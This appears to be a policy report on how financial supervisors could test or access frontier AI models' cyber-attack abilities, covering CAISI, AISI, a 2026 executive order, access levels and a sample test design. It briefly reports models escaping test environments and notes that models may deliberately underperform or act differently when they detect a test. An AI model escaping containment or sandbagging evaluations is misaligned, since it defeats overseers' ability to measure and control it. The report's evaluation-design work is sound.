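CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. In early July, Meta was still under pressure to sign, according to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026).

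Under these agreements CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's announcement does not include the results. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that tests under the new agreements would take place in classified environments.

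CAISI also had a new director in May, Chris Fall. A change of director doesn't have to interrupt the testing, but it can end an informal understanding, such as a director's promise to call a Fed official when something alarming turns up. The official would then have to reach a new understanding with the next director.

### The executive order of 2 June

A month later, Trump gave other agencies the lead on testing models' hacking skills. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring these skills within 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

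The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a group like the members of Project Glasswing. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

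Trump's order required the three agencies to consult NIST's director but did not mention CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the order might build on CAISI's evaluations, given the technical expertise there. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) pointed out that the order contained no specifics on safety testing.

The framework might contain those specifics, but the White House has kept it secret. Officials announced on 3 August that they had finalised it, but did not disclose the text, the measures they would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. In October the White House and several leading developers released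 a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes this document as also voluntary and a path towards self-regulation.

It is hard to tell how voluntary this is in practice. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported in July that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases. But the government had shown in June that it could use export controls to shut down a model, so developers had good reason to comply with its requests.

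### Where American bank supervisors fit in

Trump did not name the Fed, the OCC or the FDIC in the order. The agencies in charge may coordinate with others "as appropriate", which could include these three bank supervisors. The Treasury could be an intermediary, since the OCC is one of its bureaus and Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of all three sit. But there is no public sign of a formal channel for passing test results from CAISI or the NSA to any of them. NIST describes the TRAINS Taskforce as a group of experts on AI and national security, and does not mention bank supervisors.

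Even with a channel for sharing them, classified results would be awkward for supervisors to use. The OCC and FDIC now require examiners to base their findings on objective facts. If the NSA found that a model could use a new patch to build an attack within an hour, an OCC official with a security clearance might be allowed to read the result. But an examiner who ordered a bank to patch faster on that basis could not show the evidence to managers without clearances, so those managers could not dispute it. The NSA could avoid the problem by releasing an unclassified sentence stating how long the attack took and what kind of software was tested. Trump's order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers, but does not mention regulators.

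Another part of the order, a clearinghouse for software flaws, may be more useful to examiners. Trump told the Treasury to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should come first. The White House launched it in July. The clearinghouse should know roughly how many confirmed flaws still need a patch, and an examiner could use that number to judge whether a bank has enough staff for the next few months of repairs. It is not publicly known whether examiners receive it.

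| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of the science ministry; developers take part voluntarily | Part of NIST; developers take part voluntarily; the NSA decides which models count as "covered" |
| Timing | Usually before public release | Before and after release; the June order offers the government up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Staff | Technical specialists, on lower pay than in the private sector | Own evaluators, with help from other agencies; new director in May |
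| Publication | Detailed reports on several models | More than 40 evaluations by May; testing in classified settings |
| Links to financial authorities | The Bank of England says it works with AISI; no published agreement on sharing results | No announced channel to the Fed, OCC or FDIC; the Treasury helps to run the framework under the June order |

On the public evidence, British supervisors know more about restricted models than American supervisors do, mainly because AISI publishes so much. The US government has more influence over the developers, which are American, and that influence affected AISI in September.

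### The interruption in September

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

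The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports, but it may have lasted longer, because AISI had reportedly not received Mythos 5.1 earlier in September. A senior US official told Politico that the request had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June, however, so the policy must have been either recent or loosely applied.

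AISI could presumably have tested the new models after their launch, like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. It also lost the chance to warn British authorities in advance.

Even without a political dispute, waiting for US agencies to finish can delay a foreign supervisor by several weeks. Suppose the US government uses its full 30 days, and AISI then needs three weeks to test the model and two more to write up and publish the results. A bank supervisor who waits for the public report gets it 35 days after the trusted partners get the model. If AISI shares the results as soon as it has them, the wait falls to 21 days. If AISI starts on the same day as the Americans, the supervisor has the results nine days before the trusted partners can use the model.

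AISI's publication delays have varied. It published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI's system card, but its report on GPT-6 Astra came nearly three months after the model's release. AISI may have spent some of that time finishing the Zero Energy range rather than waiting to publish.

### Why supervisors might share a tester

Few people can run these tests well, and governments pay them less than private companies do. AISI needed five months and help from a specialist firm to build Zero Energy. If the Bank of England, the ECB, OSFI and the three US bank supervisors each built something similar, they would compete for the same experts. Regulators of power grids, hospitals and telephone networks also need to know how fast a model can exploit a new patch, so they and the financial supervisors could share one good test.

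A shared tester can also estimate success rates more precisely from the same total number of runs. If six supervisors each run a test ten times and see three successes, each can place the true success rate only between 11% and 60%. One institute that runs the same test 60 times and sees 18 successes can narrow that range to between 20% and 43%. The supervisors could get the same benefit by combining their results, but only if they all used the same simulated network and settings.

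Security may be the best reason to have a public institute run the tests. A serious test of hacking ability needs a model with its safeguards off, and each additional organisation that holds such a version adds to the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. One institute can maintain one set of secure computers and vet one group of staff. Mistakes are also easy to make, even for experienced testers. Models escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic this year, and AISI misconfigured a router in Zero Energy. A bank supervisor running its first such test would probably do worse than they did.

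Each country can use its own institute and still share tests with the others. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use it. A simulated bank network built for Inspect in London could therefore run in Washington or Frankfurt without much extra work.

Everyone who relies on a single tester inherits its errors. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, for example, apparently described an outdated version, which a second tester might have noticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar objection to Trump's order, under which the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so outsiders with the right expertise have no opportunity to catch a mistake. The think tank proposes that federally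 funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. The check would add time, but it would give a supervisor more reason to trust the result.

### Testing on a simulated bank

No published AISI or CAISI test uses a bank's network, but AISI could build a range that imitates one. The Bank of England could review the design, as the NCSC did for Zero Energy, because its examiners know which old systems British banks still run and where their networks are usually weakest. The designers would have to combine features of several banks so that a leak would not expose the defences of any one of them. If the range took as long to build as Zero Energy, work begun in January would finish in June, and AISI would then have to keep the range up to date.

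AISI might refuse, because a range for banks would take staff away from other work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, warn against overstretching its specialists and would like it to depend less on early access to new models. They suggest that AISI help set standards for testing AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body would then certify private firms that met the standards. A bank supervisor could hire one of these firms to attack a simulated bank with any model on public sale. The firm would still need the developer's permission to use a restricted model.

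### What a written agreement could fix

Many of these problems lie between the institute and the supervisor, and the two could solve them without new legislation. Bank supervisors already use written agreements to exchange confidential information with foreign counterparts. An agreement between the Bank of England and AISI, or between the Fed and CAISI, could cover the following:

- The supervisor may propose a certain number of tests each year and help to design them.
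- The institute sends the supervisor its results within a fixed number of days, whether or not it plans to publish them.
- Named staff at the supervisor may read the full results, and examiners receive a summary that they can show to a bank.
- The institute records which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were on, and tells the supervisor if a stronger version appears.

Such an agreement would also remain in force after a change of director. It would not add specialists, though the supervisor could offer to pay for some or lend its own staff.

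The institute would need the developer's cooperation for part of this. A developer that shares an unreleased model in confidence may object if the results go to a regulator that supervises its customers. The institute's agreement with the developer would therefore have to name the regulators that may see results. It could also require the developer to give notice before withdrawing access and to supply new versions when partners receive them, a term that would have helped AISI in April.

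A developer can leave a voluntary agreement or decline to sign one. Meta had not signed one with CAISI by early July, so a supervisor that relied on it would have learned nothing from CAISI about Meta's unreleased models. Only a law such as the EU's AI Act can compel a developer to take part, and even a law may fail if the developer's own government forbids access.

For the same reason, an agreement between the Bank and AISI would not have prevented the interruption in September. The British and American governments would have to agree on when each country's institute receives a new model. Bailey's letter to the Daily Mail mentions the Bank's calls for stronger international coordination on testing models before wider deployment. The White House could still withdraw from an agreement between the two governments, but Britain could insist on a notice period so that AISI could finish the tests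 it had begun.

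## Giving supervisors direct access: levels, safeguards and objections

With direct access, a bank supervisor could choose its own tests instead of relying on the results of a testing institute's tests. But direct access can mean anything from a meeting with the developer's staff to a complete copy of the model, and some forms of access would be of little use to the supervisor.

Two questions that matter to bank examiners help to compare the options: how long a model needs to turn a new patch for common banking software into a working attack, and whether a criminal could get the publicly sold version to do it.

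### A briefing from the developer

A briefing is the easiest kind of access to arrange, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, sought one in the spring. By 20 April it was collecting what its members knew about Mythos to share among regulators, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, who heads the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said officials had "work to do" in judging how serious Mythos was compared with dangers such as private credit.

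On 18 May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. Bailey had requested the briefing for the G20's finance ministries and central banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. An FSB spokesperson told Reuters that it welcomed engagement with "Anthropic and other firms". Two days later, Figueiredo and Gerace (2026) reported in *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement* that an FSB official had extended the welcome to AI developers generally.

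Public documents do not show whether the briefing took place. The FSB (2026) described its members' meeting of 1 June in London without mentioning a briefing. It named powerful frontier models as a new source of concern and warned that rushed patching may add to the problems, but the members could have learned both points elsewhere.

On 31 August, Bailey (2026) warned about the risks from frontier models in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* and asked governments to prioritise support for safe release and deployment. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) reported his warning that G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models. In its press release, the FSB (2026) added that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". That mandate is to coordinate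 financial authorities, so the FSB cannot give developers orders.

Officials at a briefing might learn things Anthropic had not published, such as that one kind of payment software had an unusual number of unrepaired flaws. They could also ask how quickly Mythos builds an attack from a patch. But Anthropic would decide which results to present, and the officials could not repeat the tests. The information also might not reach the bank supervisors who need it, because finance ministries do not examine banks and someone would have to pass it on.

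### Shah's proposal for written warnings

After a briefing, a supervisor has to decide what to tell banks. For this step, Shah proposes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the Treasury, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC work with CISA to issue joint guidance on meetings like the one Bessent and Powell held with bank chiefs on 7 April.

The guidance would set out Shah's conditions for such a meeting, which are a credible technical assessment that a model is much better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it has done so on software in use at supervised institutions, and a judgment that ordinary supervisory contacts are inadequate. The agencies could also call a meeting in other circumstances. The chief executives of systemically important banks and of major energy and healthcare organisations would have to attend in person.

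Afterwards, the agencies would send everyone a written summary within a fixed period. Each organisation would pass it to the board committee responsible for risk, document its response and consider the warning in its regular cyber risk assessments.

Shah expects agencies to object that a court might order them to hand over such a document, and that banks might treat it as a precedent. The summary could stay confidential under the bank examination privilege, which gives communications between US banks and their supervisors some protection in lawsuits. Shah also points out that the banks' lawyers are already interpreting what the April warning required, and that the agencies cannot correct those interpretations without seeing them.

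This is a good answer for banks but a weaker one for the other organisations. Guidance from bank regulators would not oblige a power company's chief executive to attend, and the privilege might not protect a summary in a hospital's files.

Shah does not specify who should make the technical assessment. If the developer's own briefing counted as one, the summary would record the developer's claims without making them more reliable. It would help if the agencies also recorded who tested the model, which version they used and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the result.

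### Tests that the developer runs

A supervisor can go further by writing the test and having the developer run it. The ECB, for example, could send Anthropic 20 recent patches for payment software and ask how many Mythos could turn into working attacks, and how fast. The ECB would need only a few specialists and no secure computers of its own, and the model would never leave Anthropic.

The ECB would then have an answer about software it had chosen, but it would not know how hard Anthropic's staff had tried or whether they had left out some runs. A formal statement from the developer can help a little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A false assurance would embarrass OpenAI if exposed, but METR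 could not check it from the statement alone.

The ECB could also check Anthropic's work by including some patches for which it already knew whether an attack was possible. Five might be patches for which specialists had built working attacks, and five might be harmless code changes that fixed nothing. If Anthropic reported failure on most of the first five, its staff had probably not tried hard enough. If it reported an attack based on one of the harmless changes, something was wrong with the scoring.

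A supervisor that depends on a developer's help may hesitate to publish results the developer dislikes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

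A bank supervisor takes no fees from Anthropic, but it will want access to the next model, and that creates pressure to go easy on the company. An agreement that covers several future models would reduce this pressure, especially if the supervisor could announce that a developer had withdrawn from it. No supervisor is publicly known to have gone easy on a developer to keep its access, but few have been in a position to do so.

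### Ordinary use of the model

A supervisor with its own account can run, vary and repeat its tests. Researchers call this black-box access, because the user sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results come from the system itself rather than a description of it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. The two positions are compatible, and later work has mostly tried to specify how much more.

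Ordinary use helps most with the question about criminals. If the supervisor's staff can get the public version to build an attack from a patch despite its safeguards, so can a criminal who buys access. If the staff fail, that doesn't prove the safeguards work, because they may have asked in the wrong way. Charnock and colleagues note that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks.

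The supervisor would learn much less about how fast the model could build an attack without safeguards, because the safeguards would interfere with the test. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent enough runs for a reliable result. A developer might suspend an account that kept asking for attacks on payment software, unless it knew the account belonged to the supervisor.

### Use with the safeguards off

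To measure the speed of an attack, the supervisor needs the developer to switch off the filters on requests and answers. It may also need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the user cannot see the model's internal workings. But this access would make a big difference to a bank supervisor, because its staff could time the model's attacks without interference from filters or refusals.

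The result would be a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because someone with better prompts and tools or more time might get more out of it. Outside evaluators often have very little time. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests. But a longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

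Wider access also increases the risk of theft and misuse, which is a serious objection at this level. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator might leak the methods it used to get past the safeguards. If each organisation with such a model had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak among ten organisations would be nearly 10%.

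This is a good reason not to give every financial regulator in the world an unrestricted model, but a weaker reason to exclude a few supervisors from a group that is already large. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Project Glasswing by June, and adding six supervisors would have increased that number by 3%. A supervisor also needs only the safeguards against hacking switched off, so the developer can leave the others on, such as those that block help with biological weapons.

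Charnock and colleagues suggest further precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and logs of everything a user does. They conclude that these measures can probably contain the risk. They may be right, but most of these methods have a longer track record in fields like financial auditing than in tests of models that can hack.

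### Internal records and the model's reasoning

When a model fails to build an attack, the supervisor may not be able to tell from its answers whether the model lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem, can help. It may also show that the model identified the task as a possible test, which matters because some models behave differently in that case. But the trace does not always accurately show how the model reached its answer.

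A supervisor could also ask for the developer's records, most usefully full reports of internal tests, with their methods and sample sizes, and figures on how many harmful requests the filters catch. The supervisor could then find out whether the developer had already tried Mythos on bank software and obtained a worse result than it published. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers report only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model seem less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

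Bank examiners are better prepared for this work than for testing a model's hacking skills. They already read policies, interview staff and check samples of records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole AI company in much the same way, including its security and how its employees use unreleased models. A bank supervisor would probably care most about who can use a restricted model and how soon the developer would notice a theft.

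However, the developer writes and keeps these records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and write that the top two are not yet feasible. So even a supervisor with extensive access to documents would have to take some of the developer's statements on trust.

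### A copy of the weights

With a copy of the weights, a supervisor could run the model on its own computers without the developer seeing the tests or being able to stop them. It could also study the model's internal calculations and train the model further. Researchers call this white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues report that it can expose dangerous abilities that other tests miss. It would also help a supervisor learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, such as how much extra training it takes to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

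The weights do not include the filters and software tools that the developer places around the model, so the supervisor could not test the complete product. It would also learn nothing about banks' defences or how many criminals had a similar model.

A developer can offer some of the benefits without handing over the weights. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the developer can let an evaluator see these probabilities. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Yes" once in a thousand attempts and otherwise refuse. An evaluator who only read the answers would have a 37% chance (0.999 to the thousandth power) of never seeing a "Yes" in a thousand attempts, while one who saw the probabilities would find the 0.001 on the first attempt.

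This works less well for a long attack, because each step depends on how the bank's systems responded to the previous step. It also carries a commercial risk, since an evaluator can use the probabilities to work out trade secrets such as the model's size.

Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of model access and information: black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, partial access to the internals for large improvements, and full access for step changes in ability or when a release decision depends on the result. By that standard, Mythos Preview would have justified deep access for some evaluator. But a bank supervisor does not decide whether a developer may release a model. To learn how quickly the model can turn a patch into an exploit, the supervisor needs the reasoning traces, the developer's own results for comparison, and a version of the model without the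 cyber safeguards. It would learn little more about banks from a copy of the weights, which somebody might steal.

### Angeloni's proposal for the ECB

One published proposal would start with the banks instead of the model. On 5 June, *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* (Angeloni, 2026), published by an institute at Bocconi University in Milan, called for a one-off ECB project on banks' cyber defences, with a short deadline and outside technical help, "if possible from Anthropic itself". The results would count towards the ECB's annual review of each bank, which sets requirements such as how much capital the bank must hold. Angeloni also wanted banks to share what they learned and to use Mythos to build better defences as well as to find flaws.

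A week later, the US export order showed how easily such a plan could fail. In July, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) concluded that early access to future models for EU institutions "cannot be assumed". The action plans the ECB requested that month resemble part of Angeloni's proposal but did not involve Mythos or help from Anthropic.

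The exercise would produce evidence about real banks, which a supervisor cannot get from access to the model alone. But linking the exercise to the annual review could discourage the cooperation that Angeloni wants. A bank that searched thoroughly and reported 300 flaws might fear being given a higher capital requirement than a bank that had barely looked. The ECB could avoid this by judging banks on how quickly they repaired flaws, not on how many they found.

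Anthropic's role is a bigger problem, because its staff would be helping to assess banks that are or might become its customers, and a bank might feel it had to buy the product to get a good review. The ECB could accept Anthropic's help in operating the model but keep the company out of any judgment about a bank.

### A test on common banking software

In one hypothetical design, a supervisor tests how quickly a restricted model can exploit new patches for a payment package that many banks use. Common software is a good choice because, as the ESRB notes, banks often run the same or similar technology, so a single flaw can expose many of them. It also means the test does not have to copy any one bank's network.

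The supervisor builds a simulated network in a secured facility and installs the package on it. The supervisor needs the supplier's permission, because commercial licences often forbid such tests. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the facility reaches it through one encrypted connection, which is the network's only link to the outside world. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported incidents during evaluations at Meta and AISI similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The supervisor's staff should therefore try to break out of the network before they connect a model to it.

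They select 20 patches issued after the model's training ended, so its training data cannot include attacks on the flaws they fix. For each patch, the model gets 30 attempts to break into a copy of the software without that patch. The supervisor runs a few more attempts with a bank's security team on duty, because AISI's published tests had no human defenders.

The supervisor holds the account used to test the model, because a bank or the supplier would have a reason to steer the tests away from its own weak points. Named staff receive logins that expire when the test ends. One person prepares each batch of tests and another has to approve it, and neither can change the logs.

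The developer needs some record of use to detect theft or misuse. But a full record would also show the developer how to attack banks, so it and the supervisor could agree that the developer will record only who used the model, when and how much, while the facility stores the rest. Either side could ask an independent party to inspect the full logs if it suspected misuse. A developer might not agree to this for its most dangerous model, and the supervisor would then have to assume that the developer could read everything the supervisor sent.

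**Bank data.** For the same reason, the network contains no real customers, passwords or bank names. The supervisor can use settings it knows from its examinations to be common among banks, with invented accounts and payments. This makes the test a little less realistic, but a leak would not expose any particular bank. That protection is especially important when the supervisor and the developer are in different countries, because the developer's government might be able to demand the records.

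**Flaws found during the test.** The model may find previously unknown flaws in software that dozens of banks use. The supervisor should tell the supplier and the national cybersecurity agency within a day. According to the ESRB, the finder of a serious flaw by custom often gives the supplier up to 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details. If another model could find the same flaw in that time, the supervisor should press for a much shorter period.

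In the meantime, the supervisor can tell all affected banks simultaneously how to reduce the risk, for instance by turning off a feature, without describing the flaw. It should also tell them when the patch will appear, so that they have staff ready to install it immediately. A bank should not receive an adverse finding for a flaw nobody had known about, but it could reasonably receive one for ignoring the supervisor's advice.

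In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost about $170. If attempts on the payment package took as long, the 600 attempts would need 9,000 hours of running time. With 25 copies of the network running at once, the supervisor could finish in 15 days, which fits within the EU code's 20 business days. If the developer allowed only a week, the supervisor could make 280 attempts, or 14 for each patch.

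The table assumes six months of work for the first test, most of it spent building the network, and one month for each later model. The salaries and facility costs are rough guesses.

| Item | First test | Each later model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight specialists, at $250,000 each per year | $1,000,000 | $167,000 |
| 600 attempts at $170 | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Secure rooms and computers, then upkeep | $400,000 | $30,000 |
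| Total | $1,502,000 | $299,000 |

Using the model makes up only 7% of the cost of the first test. The supervisor can therefore afford to pay the developer's normal price, and it should decline free credits because they would make it more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

**Staff.** The eight specialists would be hard to find. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April, surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Only 20% reported advanced use of AI, compared with 40% of financial firms, and 48% were still exploring it or not using it. As obstacles, 48% cited a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% their technology. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) highlighted the study's finding that only 24% of the authorities collected data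 on how the industry used AI. S&P Global also found that supervisors were falling behind firms, in research that included a survey of 148 of them.

Both studies concern how authorities use AI in their own work, such as spotting suspicious trades, and an authority that does this well may still not know how to test a model's hacking skills. The averages also cover very different institutions, so they are a poor guide to what the ECB or the Bank of England could do. Still, few supervisors could probably staff this facility by themselves.

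A testing institute or a private security firm could run the model for a supervisor, but one or two of the supervisor's staff would still need enough technical knowledge to notice a badly run test.

**Publication.** If the model built working attacks from 14 of the 20 patches, with a median time of six hours, an examiner could tell a bank that ten days was too slow to patch this package on systems exposed to the internet. Banks should therefore see how long the attacks took to build and the kinds of flaw involved as soon as the supervisor has checked the results. The supplier and the cybersecurity agency need the full report, and the public can have a summary once banks have installed the patches.

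The developer should have a few days to correct factual errors and ask the supervisor to remove details that would help attackers, but should have no veto. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for audits, in which outsiders get redacted versions and regulators sometimes get full reports.

Readers may take a reassuring result as a guarantee. If the model failed on all 20 patches, the developer might advertise that a central bank had found its product safe, and the supplier might say the same about its software. Bank supervisors have had this problem with their own tests. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it that October.

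The supervisor can reduce the danger by never declaring that a model or software package has passed. It would instead report what the model did in a stated number of attempts, with the version, settings and budget. It could also forbid both companies from using the result in advertising. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that the conclusions should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Here, the report would lapse when the developer released a stronger model or the supplier issued a major new version of the package.
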